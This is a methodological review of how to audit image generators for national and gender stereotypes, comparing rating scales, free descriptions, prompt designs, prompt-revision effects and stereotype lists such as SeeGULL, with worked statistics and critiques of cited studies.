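All these scales limit respondents to traits that a researcher chose in advance. In *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (2022), Nicolas, Bai and Fiske instead asked people to write down the characteristics that came to mind for a group. Their four studies had 1,470 participants in total. Software then compared the answers with dictionaries, which are lists of words about a topic. If someone wrote "smart and friendly", the program would count one word for ability and one for sociability, the paper's term for friendliness.

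The resulting taxonomy has about 14 dimensions, including the four facets, status and beliefs, as well as appearance, emotion, health, occupation, geographic origin, family, other social groups, and deviance (how unusual a group seems). The free answers predicted people's attitudes towards groups better than rating scales alone did.

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three language models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories and applied the same dictionaries to the answers. The full taxonomy covered 88% to 94% of the answers. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3. These models are old, but people's free answers are similarly varied, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to the software.

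An audit limited to warmth and competence would probably miss even more in pictures. In the human data, about 8% of the answers concerned appearance and 1.5% geographic origin. These shares would presumably rise with pictures, because viewers can comment on the person's body, clothes and surroundings without recalling any stereotype. Free answers could also reveal problems that no scale covers, such as the sexualized pictures of women that Ghosh and Caliskan found by accident.

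However, free answers are harder to score. Some match no dictionary, and a word's meaning can depend on the picture. "Colourful", for example, could describe a person's character or a dress. The researchers also built the dictionaries from English words that describe groups, so an auditor would have to check by hand how well they handle descriptions of images.

### A truce between the schools

The rival schools disagree about how many dimensions there are, what to call them and which comes first. Some of these disputes arise because the schools gave people different tasks. Abele and colleagues wrote their paper as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out a joint position. The team included Fiske, Koch and supporters of three other models.

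They agreed on two fundamental dimensions. The vertical one covers agency and competence, or "getting ahead", and the horizontal one covers communion and warmth, or "getting along". Each has the two facets described above. Beliefs can be a third dimension, depending on the context.

They also observed that researchers on the stereotype content model usually present about a dozen groups, while those on the ABC model present about 40. People comparing many groups at once may look for whatever distinguishes the groups most efficiently, and status and beliefs do this well. Someone considering how to deal with one group has more reason to ask whether it is friendly. The wording of the questionnaires also differs, since Fiske asks respondents how society views a group and Koch asks what they themselves think.

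An auditor can't avoid this problem by declaring both schools right, because an image audit also shows raters a certain number of groups. Using two groups is especially tricky because when people compare a powerful group with a less powerful one, they tend to judge the powerful group as more competent than warm and the other as more warm than competent. Abele and colleagues call this compensation. Raters who saw only German and Italian pictures side by side might reproduce the stereotype of capable Germans and warm Italians even if the pictures differed little. Mixing in pictures of other nations, or showing each rater only one nation, would reduce that risk.

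### Direction and representativeness

A rating scale shows which pole of a trait people link to a group, for example competent or incompetent. Nicolas and colleagues call this direction. They distinguish it from representativeness, which is how much of the group's stereotype concerns that trait at all. In a simple form, one can calculate both from free answers:

representativeness = words about the trait / all words

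direction = (high words − low words) / words about the trait

Suppose raters write 20 words about pictures of Germans. Twelve concern competence, nine favourably and three unfavourably. The representativeness of competence is 12/20, or 0.6, and its direction is (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5. For pictures of Brazilians, only four of 20 words concern competence, three favourably and one unfavourably. The direction is again 0.5, but the representativeness is 0.2. An audit of direction alone would find that the generator treats the two nations equally, although it mostly shows Germans, but not Brazilians, doing skilled work.

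People can stereotype two groups differently even when they rate them similarly. For example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when describing them in their own words, they mostly use words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors.

In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (2024), Nicolas and Caliskan looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and in SBERT, which turns sentences into vectors. For terms such as "engineer" or "Hindu", direction explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in representativeness, so the two are largely separate measures. ChatGPT's answers about Christians and Hindus differed by only 0.08 standard deviations in how favourable they were on warmth, but warmth was more representative of Christians by 3.38 standard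 deviations.

Some of their other examples are less convincing. They call the warmth scores of men and women similar because the difference was not statistically significant, but it was a full standard deviation. With so few answers per group, even a large difference can fail a significance test.

In a second experiment, which is closer to image audits of ethnic stereotypes, Nicolas and Caliskan replaced the group terms with surnames common among Hispanic, Asian and white Americans. In both models, Hispanic and white surnames differed little in the direction of competence but clearly in its representativeness. However, the two measures overlapped more than in the first experiment. For ChatGPT, direction explained 37% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 27% for competence.

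Representativeness also affects how much direction matters. The direction of competence in ChatGPT's stereotype of a group predicted how positively the model evaluated the group overall only when competence made up a large part of that stereotype.

Rating scales don't show which traits a picture brings to mind. A rater asked to score the competence of a dancing Brazilian will choose a number even if the picture gave no reason to think about competence. An auditor who wants both ratings and free descriptions should collect the descriptions first, because the scale's words would otherwise probably turn up in them.

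### Validated for what?

The strongest argument for using these instruments is their record in studies of people. The stereotype content model alone has support from about 50 countries, according to Abele and colleagues. But in those studies, people judged groups by name. Fiske's respondents read the word "Asians" and reported what American society thinks of them. A rater in an image audit reports an impression of one invented person, so the two ratings measure different things even if both answer "How sincere?" on the same five-point scale.

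Testing specialists judge a test's validity separately for each use. A vocabulary test may measure verbal ability well in native speakers, but recent immigrants' scores will partly reflect how long they have lived in the country. Similarly, a warmth scale that works for group names could end up measuring smiling when people use it to rate pictures.

The scales may transfer to pictures of people. Abele and colleagues note that warmth and competence also describe how people see animals and companies, which are further from the scales' original use. But an attractive face might raise all twelve ratings at once, merging warmth and competence into general liking. If a generator makes nearly everyone smile, friendliness may vary too little to measure. The questionnaire also refers to how society views a group, which has no obvious equivalent for one person in a picture.

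Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, faced a similar problem when they used the stereotype content model to score words by computer. They first tested the method on 3,159 words that earlier researchers had labelled as high or low in warmth or competence, and their best version classified about 85% correctly. They then took 24 groups whose position in the model was known from surveys and scored the words that crowd workers had associated with them. The scores placed 67% of the groups in the expected combination of warmth and competence.

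Checking how the program classifies words is more informative than comparing its placement of groups with surveys. If the program classifies "dishonest" as warm, it has made a mistake. But it placed Arabs among the competent but cold groups, while surveys put them among the incompetent and cold ones. The method may have failed, or the crowd workers may really have chosen different words from the survey respondents. Image audits have the same difficulty because they are meant to find out whether a generator reproduces human stereotypes. A match with the norms therefore cannot also be the main proof that the scale works on pictures.

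An auditor needs some pictures for which the right answer is known beforehand. The auditor could generate pictures of the same person helping a stranger and pushing a stranger aside, and check that the warmth ratings differ. They could also change only how expensive the person's clothes look, and check that the ability ratings stay the same. If more expensive clothes raise the ability ratings, the increase may come from a real prejudice among the raters, but the auditor must report that the ratings partly reflect visible wealth.

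The auditor should also recalculate the original surveys' statistics on the new ratings. The Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 comes from Massachusetts students' ratings of groups, and the same six items could be much less consistent when raters judge photographs. The auditor should check whether warmth and competence are still separate dimensions and whether raters agree about the same picture.

The auditor needs new evidence for each further change in how the instrument is used. If a vision-language model replaces the human raters, its scores have to agree with theirs for every nation in the audit, not just overall. If raters from another country take part, the auditor has to test whether the scale works the same way in both populations (measurement invariance). A new generator may require less testing, unless its pictures look very different from those in the original tests.

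All this makes a tested instrument less of a shortcut than it first appears. Its advantage over hand-picked labels is that the auditor knows what the items should measure and how they behave with people, and so can tell when they stop working. Which instrument is worth that effort depends on the question:

| Audit question | Suitable instrument | Main risk with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Which specific traits do viewers see in each nation? | Adjective checklist with an updated list | Missing any trait that is not on the list |
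| Do some nations look friendlier or more capable than others? | Warmth and competence scales | Measuring smiles and wealth instead |
| Do people look honest as well as friendly, and able as well as confident? | Facet scales | Too few visible signs of honesty and ability |
| Do some nations look poorer or more old-fashioned? | Agency and beliefs pairs of the ABC model | Treating ordinary local dress as a distortion |
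| Do the pictures contain stereotypes that the auditor did not expect? | Free descriptions, coded with the taxonomy | Words that the dictionaries miss or misread |
| Does one trait dominate the portrayal of a nation? | Free descriptions for representativeness, then scales for direction | Scale words influencing the descriptions if raters see them first |

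## Writing the prompts and finding where a stereotype enters

Auditors can use the chosen instrument's words in two ways, which support different claims. They can put the words in the prompt, for example by asking for "a friendly person", and record who appears. Or they can prompt for "an Italian person" and have raters judge the picture on a scale made from the words.

### Trait prompts and group prompts

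Trait prompts measure composition, meaning who appears in the pictures. If 80 of 100 pictures of "a competent person" show men, the generator mostly draws men for that prompt. The result needs a baseline, because a generator that also draws 80 men for "a person" has not linked men with competence. Group prompts measure portrayal, meaning how the pictures depict a named group. They can support the claim that a generator makes Italians look friendlier than Germans, for example.

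A result from one design does not imply the matching result from the other. Suppose that 90% of the poor people in some collection of pictures have dark skin, that 2% of all the people look poor and that 30% have dark skin. Bayes' rule gives the share of dark-skinned people who look poor:

P(poor | dark skin) = P(dark skin | poor) × P(poor) / P(dark skin) = 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.3 = 0.06

So nearly all the poor people are dark-skinned, but only 6% of the dark-skinned people look poor. Each prompt to a generator produces its own set of pictures, so the auditor can't use this formula to get from one result to the other and has to run both tests to make both claims.

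Surveys of stereotypes usually start with a group and collect the traits people associate with it, so their norms apply directly to prompts that name a group. For prompts that name a trait, the norms give only rough predictions about who should appear in the images.

Trait prompts also require viewers to recognise the group, which is a serious problem for nationality. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of three prompts about the same scene. One prompt might describe a person sprinting on a track, another a Black person sprinting and the third a white person sprinting. A vision-language model judged which of the two groups, if either, each picture showed. In the 35 scenes about nationality, it recognised both requested nationalities in at most 7% of cases. When the prompt left nationality open, two different judges classified 86% and 93% of the pictures as "neither".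 They did better on the scenes labelled "race", recognising both requested groups in 35% and 27% of cases.

An auditor therefore needs prompts that name a group to measure national stereotypes. Asking for competent people and looking for Germans in the images can't show whether a generator associates competence with Germans. Trait prompts like this can still reveal links with skin tone, gender or age, which viewers can judge from a portrait.

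The sets of three prompts also test whether users can override a stereotype. In scenes where Qwen-Image had drawn the stereotype in all three pictures from the open prompt, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. These scenes are hard cases by design, because Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidates in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype.

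### Sixteen trait pairs as prompts

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023), in *A Friendly Face*, made trait prompts from the 16 pairs of opposites in the ABC model. They put each of the 32 words into the template "portrait of a … person". In October 2022, they used DALL-E 2, Midjourney v3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each generate 12 images per word and 24 baseline images of "a person", for a total of 408 images per generator.

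The three researchers labelled every picture themselves for apparent gender, skin colour and age, and averaged their labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 to 0.92 for gender but only 0.54 to 0.64 for skin colour, partly because the lighting varied.

Earlier surveys had used these traits, so Fraser and colleagues could make predictions that their results might contradict, which is an advantage over a study with hand-picked prompts. For example, they predicted from surveys of North American stereotypes that words for high agency would produce older, lighter-skinned men. The table compares their predictions with the results. "Reversed" means a significant difference in the opposite direction, and a dash means no significant difference.

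| Prediction | DALL-E 2 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agency: more men | – | Confirmed | – |
| High agency: lighter skin | – | – | – |
| High agency: older | Reversed | Confirmed | – |
| Progressive beliefs: younger | Confirmed | – | Confirmed |
| Progressive beliefs: lighter skin | – | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| High communion: more women | – | Confirmed | Confirmed |
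| High communion: lighter skin | Reversed | – | Reversed |
| High communion: older | Reversed | Reversed | – |

Eight of the 24 predictions held, five were reversed and eleven showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the trait words did affect who appeared, but the surveys predicted the direction of the effect poorly.

In the most surprising reversal, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew lighter-skinned people for unflattering words such as "threatening". OpenAI had taken steps to reduce harmful stereotypes in DALL-E 2, which might explain its result, but Stable Diffusion's developers left that responsibility to users and their generator showed the same reversal. More generally, Fraser and colleagues suggest that a generator may never learn some expected links because people who write captions often leave out what they take for granted.

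All three generators tended to draw darker-skinned men for "poor", which is one of the clearest findings but does not appear in the table. None of them linked low agency as a whole with darker skin, because the other agency words diluted the effect. "Traditional" was also unusual, producing darker-skinned women, often in traditional dress. Both words describe something a picture can show directly. An auditor who reported only the averages for agency, beliefs and communion would have missed the result for poverty, so audits should also publish the results for single items.

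Nicolas and colleagues define representativeness as the share of a group's stereotype that concerns a trait. Fraser and colleagues use the term more loosely, for DALL-E 2's tendency to draw more men than women at both ends of every dimension. DALL-E 2 also drew mostly men when prompted with "a person", so that tendency may be unrelated to the traits.

The comparison between generators also has a weakness. To get colour photographs, the researchers added "Kodak Portra 400", the name of a film, to the prompts for Midjourney and Stable Diffusion but not for DALL-E 2. The name may itself be associated with certain kinds of portrait subjects. Using a baseline prompt that also names the film corrects for this within one generator, but not between generators.

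### When "warm" is a temperature

The original ABC scale contains the words "warm" and "cold", which people answering a questionnaire understand as describing character. When Fraser and colleagues used these words as prompts, they got pictures of people who were freezing, so they replaced the pair with "friendly" and "unfriendly". They also replaced "repellent" with "unpleasant", and replaced "unconfident" and "unassertive", which are very rare in ordinary English, with "meek" and "passive".

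These changes were sensible, but they affected four of the 16 pairs, and the evidence that the scale works comes from studies that used the original words. "Friendly" is narrower than "warm". "Meek" suggests gentleness as well as a lack of confidence, so a pair that should measure agency may now partly measure communion.

An auditor who replaces items can have people rate several groups on both versions of the scale. If the two versions rank the groups in nearly the same order, the new words probably measure the same thing for people. The auditor also needs to check that the generator's pictures show what the new words mean. Raters who have not seen the prompt could judge how confident the person seems in pictures of "a meek person". If they don't see a lack of confidence, the prompt has failed, and the auditor can learn little about stereotypes of meekness from whether the pictures show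 men or women.

With group prompts, the auditor can usually keep the original words, because people read the scale and the generator never sees it.

### Competent men

*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) based its prompts on the stereotype content model but studied gender rather than nationality. The researchers used each of three generators to make 64 images per prompt, asking for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a competent person or a warm person. They collected half the images in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, so that a temporary change in a generator would not determine the results. The table gives the percentage of images that showed women.

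| Generator | Person | Warm person | Competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5 | 81.3 | 0 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 42.2 |
| All three | 73.4 | 71.4 | 23.4 |

The word "competent" had a large effect in every generator. Across all three, it nearly tripled the share of men, from 26.6% to 76.6%, and multiplied the odds of getting a man by 9.03. Weinmann and colleagues confuse odds with probability when they write that a man became about nine times more likely.

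Women made up 84.4% of the people Midjourney drew for the baseline prompt, "a person", and 42.2% for "a competent person". An auditor who had tested only the second prompt would have seen an almost balanced result and missed one of the largest shifts in the study.

The word "warm" made almost no difference to the share of women, although the stereotype content model predicts an increase. This result is hard to interpret because two of the generators already drew more than 80% women for "a person", which left little room for an increase. Weinmann and colleagues also acknowledge that the generators may have taken "warm" as a temperature and drawn people in woolly hats. They suggest "friendly" or "trustworthy" for future studies, much as Fraser and colleagues had done.

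In the same study, Weinmann and colleagues also used group prompts, generating 384 pictures of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" and measuring the people's appearance. They had planned to count smiles, but every face from DALL-E 3 smiled, as did 97.3% of those from Stable Diffusion, while Midjourney produced only two smiling faces. They instead measured the curve of the lips in the DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion pictures, and found that women smiled more broadly than men. Across all three generators, women also tilted their heads more, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men.

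An audit of nations could easily have the same problem. Comparing warmth scores between DALL-E 3 and Midjourney would also mostly compare the products' house styles. A small pilot would reveal both problems before the auditor chooses a measure.

### Text that the user never wrote

If pictures of Finland keep showing snow, the auditor will want to know whether it comes from the auditor's wording, the language of the prompt, the revision of the prompt or the image model.

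Some prompt revisions determine an audit's result on their own. In an example from Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 received the prompt "a family", and the revised prompt specified an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other backgrounds. When Imagen 4 received "a couple", the revised prompt described a man and a woman on a beach at sunset, both smiling. An auditor who counted skin tones in the first image or smiles in the second would be measuring what a language model had written.

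Prompt revision also seems to affect clothing. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, found that one generator's revisions added the word "traditional" to the prompts for 50.3% of images that showed traditional dress, but only 16.6% of the others.

A language model can also introduce a stereotype without producing a readable revised prompt. In some generators, it follows a system prompt, a standing instruction on how to interpret requests, and passes its interpretation to the image model as a vector. In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) removed this instruction for neutral prompts such as "a botanist". This weakened the vectors' associations with gender before any picture was generated. When the researchers turned the vectors from the unmodified systems back into words, the demographic details matched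 those in the finished pictures 64% of the time. The words and pictures could match for other reasons, so the effect of removing the instruction is stronger evidence.

### WORLDVIEW's measures of revision

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to study revision separately from the image model. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and policing. They then translated each prompt for 31 pairs of a language and a country or region, and added the place name. For example, "a living room" became the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Native speakers checked the translations. Together with the 280 baseline prompts, this makes 8,960 prompts.

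The systems were DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, all of which returned their revised prompts to developers. Urman and colleagues measured how far each revised prompt for a place differed from the revised baseline prompt. They turned both texts into vectors and calculated a markedness score:

markedness = 1 − cos(baseline prompt, prompt for the place)

The United States had the lowest average scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. The order was moderately consistent across systems.

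As with distances between pictures, a high score does not necessarily indicate a stereotype. The comparison also mixes country with language, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the Finnish ones were not. Revision can also vary from one request to the next, so even two revisions of the same baseline prompt would probably score above zero. Measuring the difference between such revisions would show how much of the American score is due to chance.

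A separate flattening score measures whether the revisions apply the same few words to every subject. Urman and colleagues took the words that each system had added and removed place names and filler. They then used TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for words common in one set of texts and rare in the others, to find the words most distinctive of each place. The score is the average of two fractions:

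prevalence = distinctive words / all different words added

spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words / all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a system adds 1,000 different words to prompts about Switzerland and 180 of them are distinctive. At least one of the top ten, such as "alpine" or "chalet", appears in 252 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is 0.18, spread is 0.90 and flattening is 0.54.

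The real scores were similar. All three Swiss sets (German, French and Italian) scored above 0.48 in every system, and Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT-Image. In the Swiss and Nordic sets, the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, whatever their subject. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. Two rich European countries were flattened most, although the paper's abstract emphasises non-Western places.

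The arithmetic mean in this formula does not penalise unbalanced scores, although Urman and colleagues say they chose it for that reason, arguing that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) does penalise them, and it would be only 0.40 for the invented Swiss figures. A country with a prevalence of 0.40 and a spread of 0.60 would score lower than Switzerland on the arithmetic mean (0.50) but higher on the geometric mean (0.49), so the order of countries depends partly on which mean is used. The Swiss result still makes sense on spread alone, since a chalet has little to do with most of the 280 subjects.

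The added words are the easiest part to interpret. Prompts about Egypt gained pyramids and sphinxes, and those about Mexico gained sombreros and mariachi bands. DALL-E 3's revision of "an opposition politician in Australia" put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in front. These are obvious clichés, but "neon", one of the distinctive words for Taiwan, is less clearly one. The researchers judged the lists by reading them, and a survey of what people associate with Taiwan would give a firmer answer.

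### The same prompt with and without revision

These scores don't show that the revision caused the stereotypes in the pictures, because the image model might have drawn the koala from the original prompt too. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open image models without a revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, and kept the other settings the same. The test covered only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

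The researchers then compared the words a vision-language model used to describe the pictures. The table gives some of the significant changes for Flux, as the percentage of pictures whose description contained each word.

| Place in the prompt | Word | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0 | 8.8 |
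| Australia | desert | 0 | 14.3 |
| United States | suburban | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| India | kurta | 7.8 | 16.7 |

With either model, revising the prompts made 13 to 15 words significantly more common and at most two rarer. Markedness, now calculated from the descriptions, also rose significantly for all four countries in Flux and for all but India in SDXL. India was different because the image models drew some clichés, such as bindis and dhotis, even when the prompts had not been revised. Revision added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Fixing the revision would therefore remove only some of the stereotypes.

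With the revised prompts, average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. Some individual scores exceed 1, which is impossible under the published formula, so the scores from this test are useful only for comparing the original and revised prompts, not for comparing with the main scores.

The comparison is good evidence that the revised text causes some of the stereotyping, because each model's own biases affect both sets of images. But the revised prompts are also longer and more detailed than the originals. Another test could add equally long descriptions without cultural content to the original prompts. If Union Jacks still became more common, length would be part of the explanation.

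The test also covers only English prompts, one reviser and two image models that OpenAI does not use. Urman and colleagues chose the reviser, a small language model called gpt-5.4-nano, and a consumer product's reviser may write differently. In a follow-up on Switzerland, they compared translated prompts, English prompts and revised English prompts. Revision again added recognisable clichés, including fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are more closely associated with Bavaria and Austria.

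WORLDVIEW's selection of places is also uneven. It includes only one country from sub-Saharan Africa (Cameroon), one from Latin America (Mexico) and none from Southeast Asia. All three systems come from OpenAI or Google. Urman and colleagues had wanted to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt.

### Snow from a Finnish prompt

In WORLDVIEW, snow appeared in pictures when the prompt named Finland. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) found in *SoS* that writing the prompt in Finnish can be enough to produce snow. They prompted seven open generators for people of 171 cultural identities in 14 languages, with translations by native speakers. A prompt might ask in Finnish for a German person. Ideally, the picture would be much the same as for the equivalent English prompt.

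SoS stands for "surface over semantics", where the surface is the language of the prompt and the semantics is its meaning. The score compares each picture's CLIP vector with two averages, one of all pictures of the requested culture and one of all pictures from prompts in that language:

SoS = cos(average for the culture, picture) − cos(average for the language, picture)

If a picture of a German from a Finnish prompt has a similarity of 0.70 to the average picture of a German and 0.75 to the average picture from a Finnish prompt, its score is −0.05. A negative score means the picture resembles others from the same prompt language more than others of the same culture.

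Six of the seven generators had a negative average, and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest (−0.048). The exception was AltDiffusion (0.05), which supports nine of the languages. Even AltDiffusion leaned towards the language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not trained it on. Models often produced snowy forests from Finnish prompts, and in one Stable Diffusion version more than 68% of the pictures contained trees.

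A model can get a negative score without stereotyping. Kandinsky 3 often drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes for prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Korean and several other languages it did not support. These pictures resemble one another, probably because the model couldn't interpret the prompts, and the resemblance lowers the score. The auditor has to look at the pictures to tell whether a negative score reflects a stereotype or this kind of failure.

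Holtermann and colleagues compared the score with human judgement on 450 images. Three people chose which of five cultures best matched each image, and the score agreed with their majority vote 74% of the time. It did better on non-English prompts (79.1%), where it slightly outperformed a more common CLIP-based method.

These results may not carry over directly to commercial products. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned all their revised prompts in English, so the image model may never receive the Finnish text, although the original language could still influence the revision. Friedrich and colleagues found that gender stereotypes vary between languages and warn that prompt engineering may not help, so auditors shouldn't expect careful wording to remove such effects.

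### Rules for prompts and records

In audits of nations, Holtermann and colleagues asked for "a German person", Ghosh and colleagues asked for "a person from India", and WORLDVIEW used scenes "in Italy". These phrases refer to identity, origin and place, respectively. A Turkish citizen in Berlin, for example, is from Turkey but in Germany. An auditor should choose the phrase that matches the claim, use it for every nation, and repeat part of the audit with another phrase. Holtermann and colleagues found stable results when they changed "a photo of" to "a photorealistic image of", but they did not vary the form they used for nationality.

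Trait words belong in group prompts only if the auditor wants to test whether users can override a stereotype. Asking for "a friendly Dutch person" and then rating friendliness mostly measures how well the generator follows the prompt. Every audit also needs prompts without a nationality, in more than one wording. Balestri recommends treating these prompts as probes of a generator's defaults, because they are not neutral.

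The safest way to separate the effect of language from that of nationality is to ask for both Germans and Finns in German, Finnish and English. If snow appears behind Finns in every language, the nationality is the cause, but if it also appears behind Germans when the prompt is in Finnish, the language is. Native speakers should check that a translation hasn't made "person" sound male or female.

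The number of images depends on the size of the difference that matters. For a share p in n images, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a share of 50%, the margin of error is 28 percentage points with 12 images per word, as in Fraser and colleagues' study, and 12 points with 64 images. None of Stable Diffusion's 64 images of competent people showed a woman, but the true share of women could still be almost 5%.

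For ratings, a common rule of thumb gives the number of images needed per nation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings between images:

n = 16 s² / d²

If s is 1 point on a five-point scale and the auditor wants to detect a difference of 0.3 points, they need about 178 images. It is better to spread these over several wordings and activities, because repeating one prompt 178 times would give a precise result about that prompt alone.

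Finally, the auditor should save every original and revised prompt with the picture it produced, the date, the exact model and the settings. The auditor should also record refusals. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of WORLDVIEW's political prompts about mainland China, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking countries. Pictures that the auditor replaces should be saved too. Weinmann and colleagues had to regenerate 59 Midjourney images, mostly because the face was not visible enough, but in an audit of nations a face turned away or covered could be part of the portrayal.

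If a company hides the revised prompts, an auditor can still test the product as people use it and report how it depicts Finns, but can't tell whether any snow in the images came from the prompt reviser or the image model.

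## Scoring images against lists of known national stereotypes

One way to check generated images for national stereotypes is to collect the beliefs people hold about each nation, then see whether the pictures show them. For example, an auditor would count snow in pictures of Finns as a stereotype if it appears on a list of what people say about Finns. The method descends from Katz and Braly's adjective checklist.

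### Collecting the beliefs

The main list of national stereotypes is SeeGULL, which includes the stereotype that Dutch people are blunt. To build it, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) started with 100 known stereotypes about nationalities. They showed the language models PaLM, GPT-3 and T0 two of these at a time and had them continue the pattern. The models produced 80,977 different candidate stereotypes, including some about American and Indian states. Prompts with more examples produced fewer new stereotypes.

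Language models also produce pairs that look like stereotypes but nobody believes. The researchers therefore ranked the candidates by salience, which is high when a model often links an attribute to one country and rarely to others in the same region. They took the top 1,000 pairs for each of eight world regions and asked three annotators living in that region whether they knew each pair as a common opinion, even if they disagreed with it. In total, 7,750 pairs were recognised as stereotypes by at least one annotator, but only 1,171 by all three.

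Jha and colleagues reasonably avoided a majority vote, because people in the same region can know different stereotypes. But three annotators are too few to show how widely a society shares a belief. If 30% of a region's people know a stereotype, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of the three knows it. If only 10% know it, there is a 27% chance that at least one will mark it. Katz and Braly surveyed 100 students, so their percentages are much more precise.

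The list also depends on who is asked. In a second round, the researchers surveyed people who lived in North America but identified with a group in each region. All three North American annotators recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, but none of the annotators living in the region did. Two annotators in the region knew the stereotype that the Japanese are greedy, but nobody in the North American group did.

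An auditor who uses the English list will also miss most of the stereotypes about nations that people express in other languages. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (2024) contains 25,861 stereotypes collected in 20 languages and 23 countries, and only about 5% of them also appear in the English list. The overlap is low partly because 10,292 entries concern regional groups that the English list did not cover. Even so, the highest overlap for any one language and country was 13.2%, for Spanish in Spain.

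### From 1,994 attributes to 385

Many of these beliefs are hard to see in a picture. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, asked three annotators whether an image could show each of SeeGULL's 1,994 attributes. They counted an attribute as visual only if all three agreed that it was, which left 385, or about a fifth. These included "sombrero" and also "poor", because viewers can infer poverty from visible signs. They excluded attributes such as "intelligent" and "kind".

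The remaining attributes are very unevenly distributed. Australians have 63 and Mexicans 46, while about 30 nationalities, including Canadians, Ukrainians and Omanis, have one each. SeeGULL allowed 1,000 candidates per region, and Australia shared its region with New Zealand, while European countries shared theirs with dozens of others. Australians' high count is therefore probably a result of this limit rather than evidence that they attract more visual stereotypes than everyone else.

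The researchers then generated 15 pictures of each of 135 groups with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three short prompts, such as one asking for "a photo of" a person of that nationality. Three raters judged each picture without seeing which nationality the prompt had named. They saw five attributes at a time, ticked those that the picture showed and drew a box around the evidence. Half the attributes were stereotypes of that nationality, and the other half were visual attributes drawn at random from those not linked to it. In total, the raters judged 40,057 image-attribute pairs.

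### Counting the ticks

The basic measure is the likelihood of an attribute in a nation's pictures. If raters saw the attribute n times and ticked it k times, then:

L = k / n

Jha and colleagues average this over a nation's stereotypical attributes and, separately, over an equal number of random ones. The ratio of the two averages is the nation's stereotypical tendency:

tendency = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

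Without the random attributes as a control, a high likelihood for stereotypical attributes would prove little, because some raters tick many attributes and some attributes suit almost any portrait. On average, raters found stereotypical attributes three times as often as random ones. Across the nations in the published tables, the average likelihood is roughly 0.12 for stereotypical attributes and 0.04 for random ones.

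The ratio for a single nation is much less trustworthy. Suppose a nation has two stereotypical attributes. Fifteen pictures and three raters give 90 judgements of stereotypical attributes and 90 of random ones. If raters tick the stereotypical attributes nine times, the result depends almost entirely on a few stray ticks for the random ones:

| Random ticks out of 90 | Ratio | Difference in likelihood |
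|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.07 |

If one rater sees a brown jacket and ticks "brown", the ratio of the likelihoods can fall from infinity to nine. The difference between them hardly changes, so it is the better statistic for comparing nations.

The real results show the same fragility:

| Group | L (stereotypical) | L (random) | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 0.35 | 0.00 | Infinite |
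| Thai | 0.01 | 0.00 | Infinite |
| Nigerian | 0.08 | 0.00 (rounded) | 27.30 |
| Nepali | 0.32 | 0.05 | 5.94 |
| Mexican | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.17 |
| Nepalese | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Twenty groups, including the Togolese and the Thais, have an infinite ratio, the highest possible score, although raters found stereotypes about 35 times as often in the Togolese pictures as in the Thai ones. Mexicans score far below the Thais, even though Stable Diffusion often drew them with the expected attributes. Another 18 groups have a ratio below one, meaning that the random attributes fitted their pictures better than the stereotypes did.

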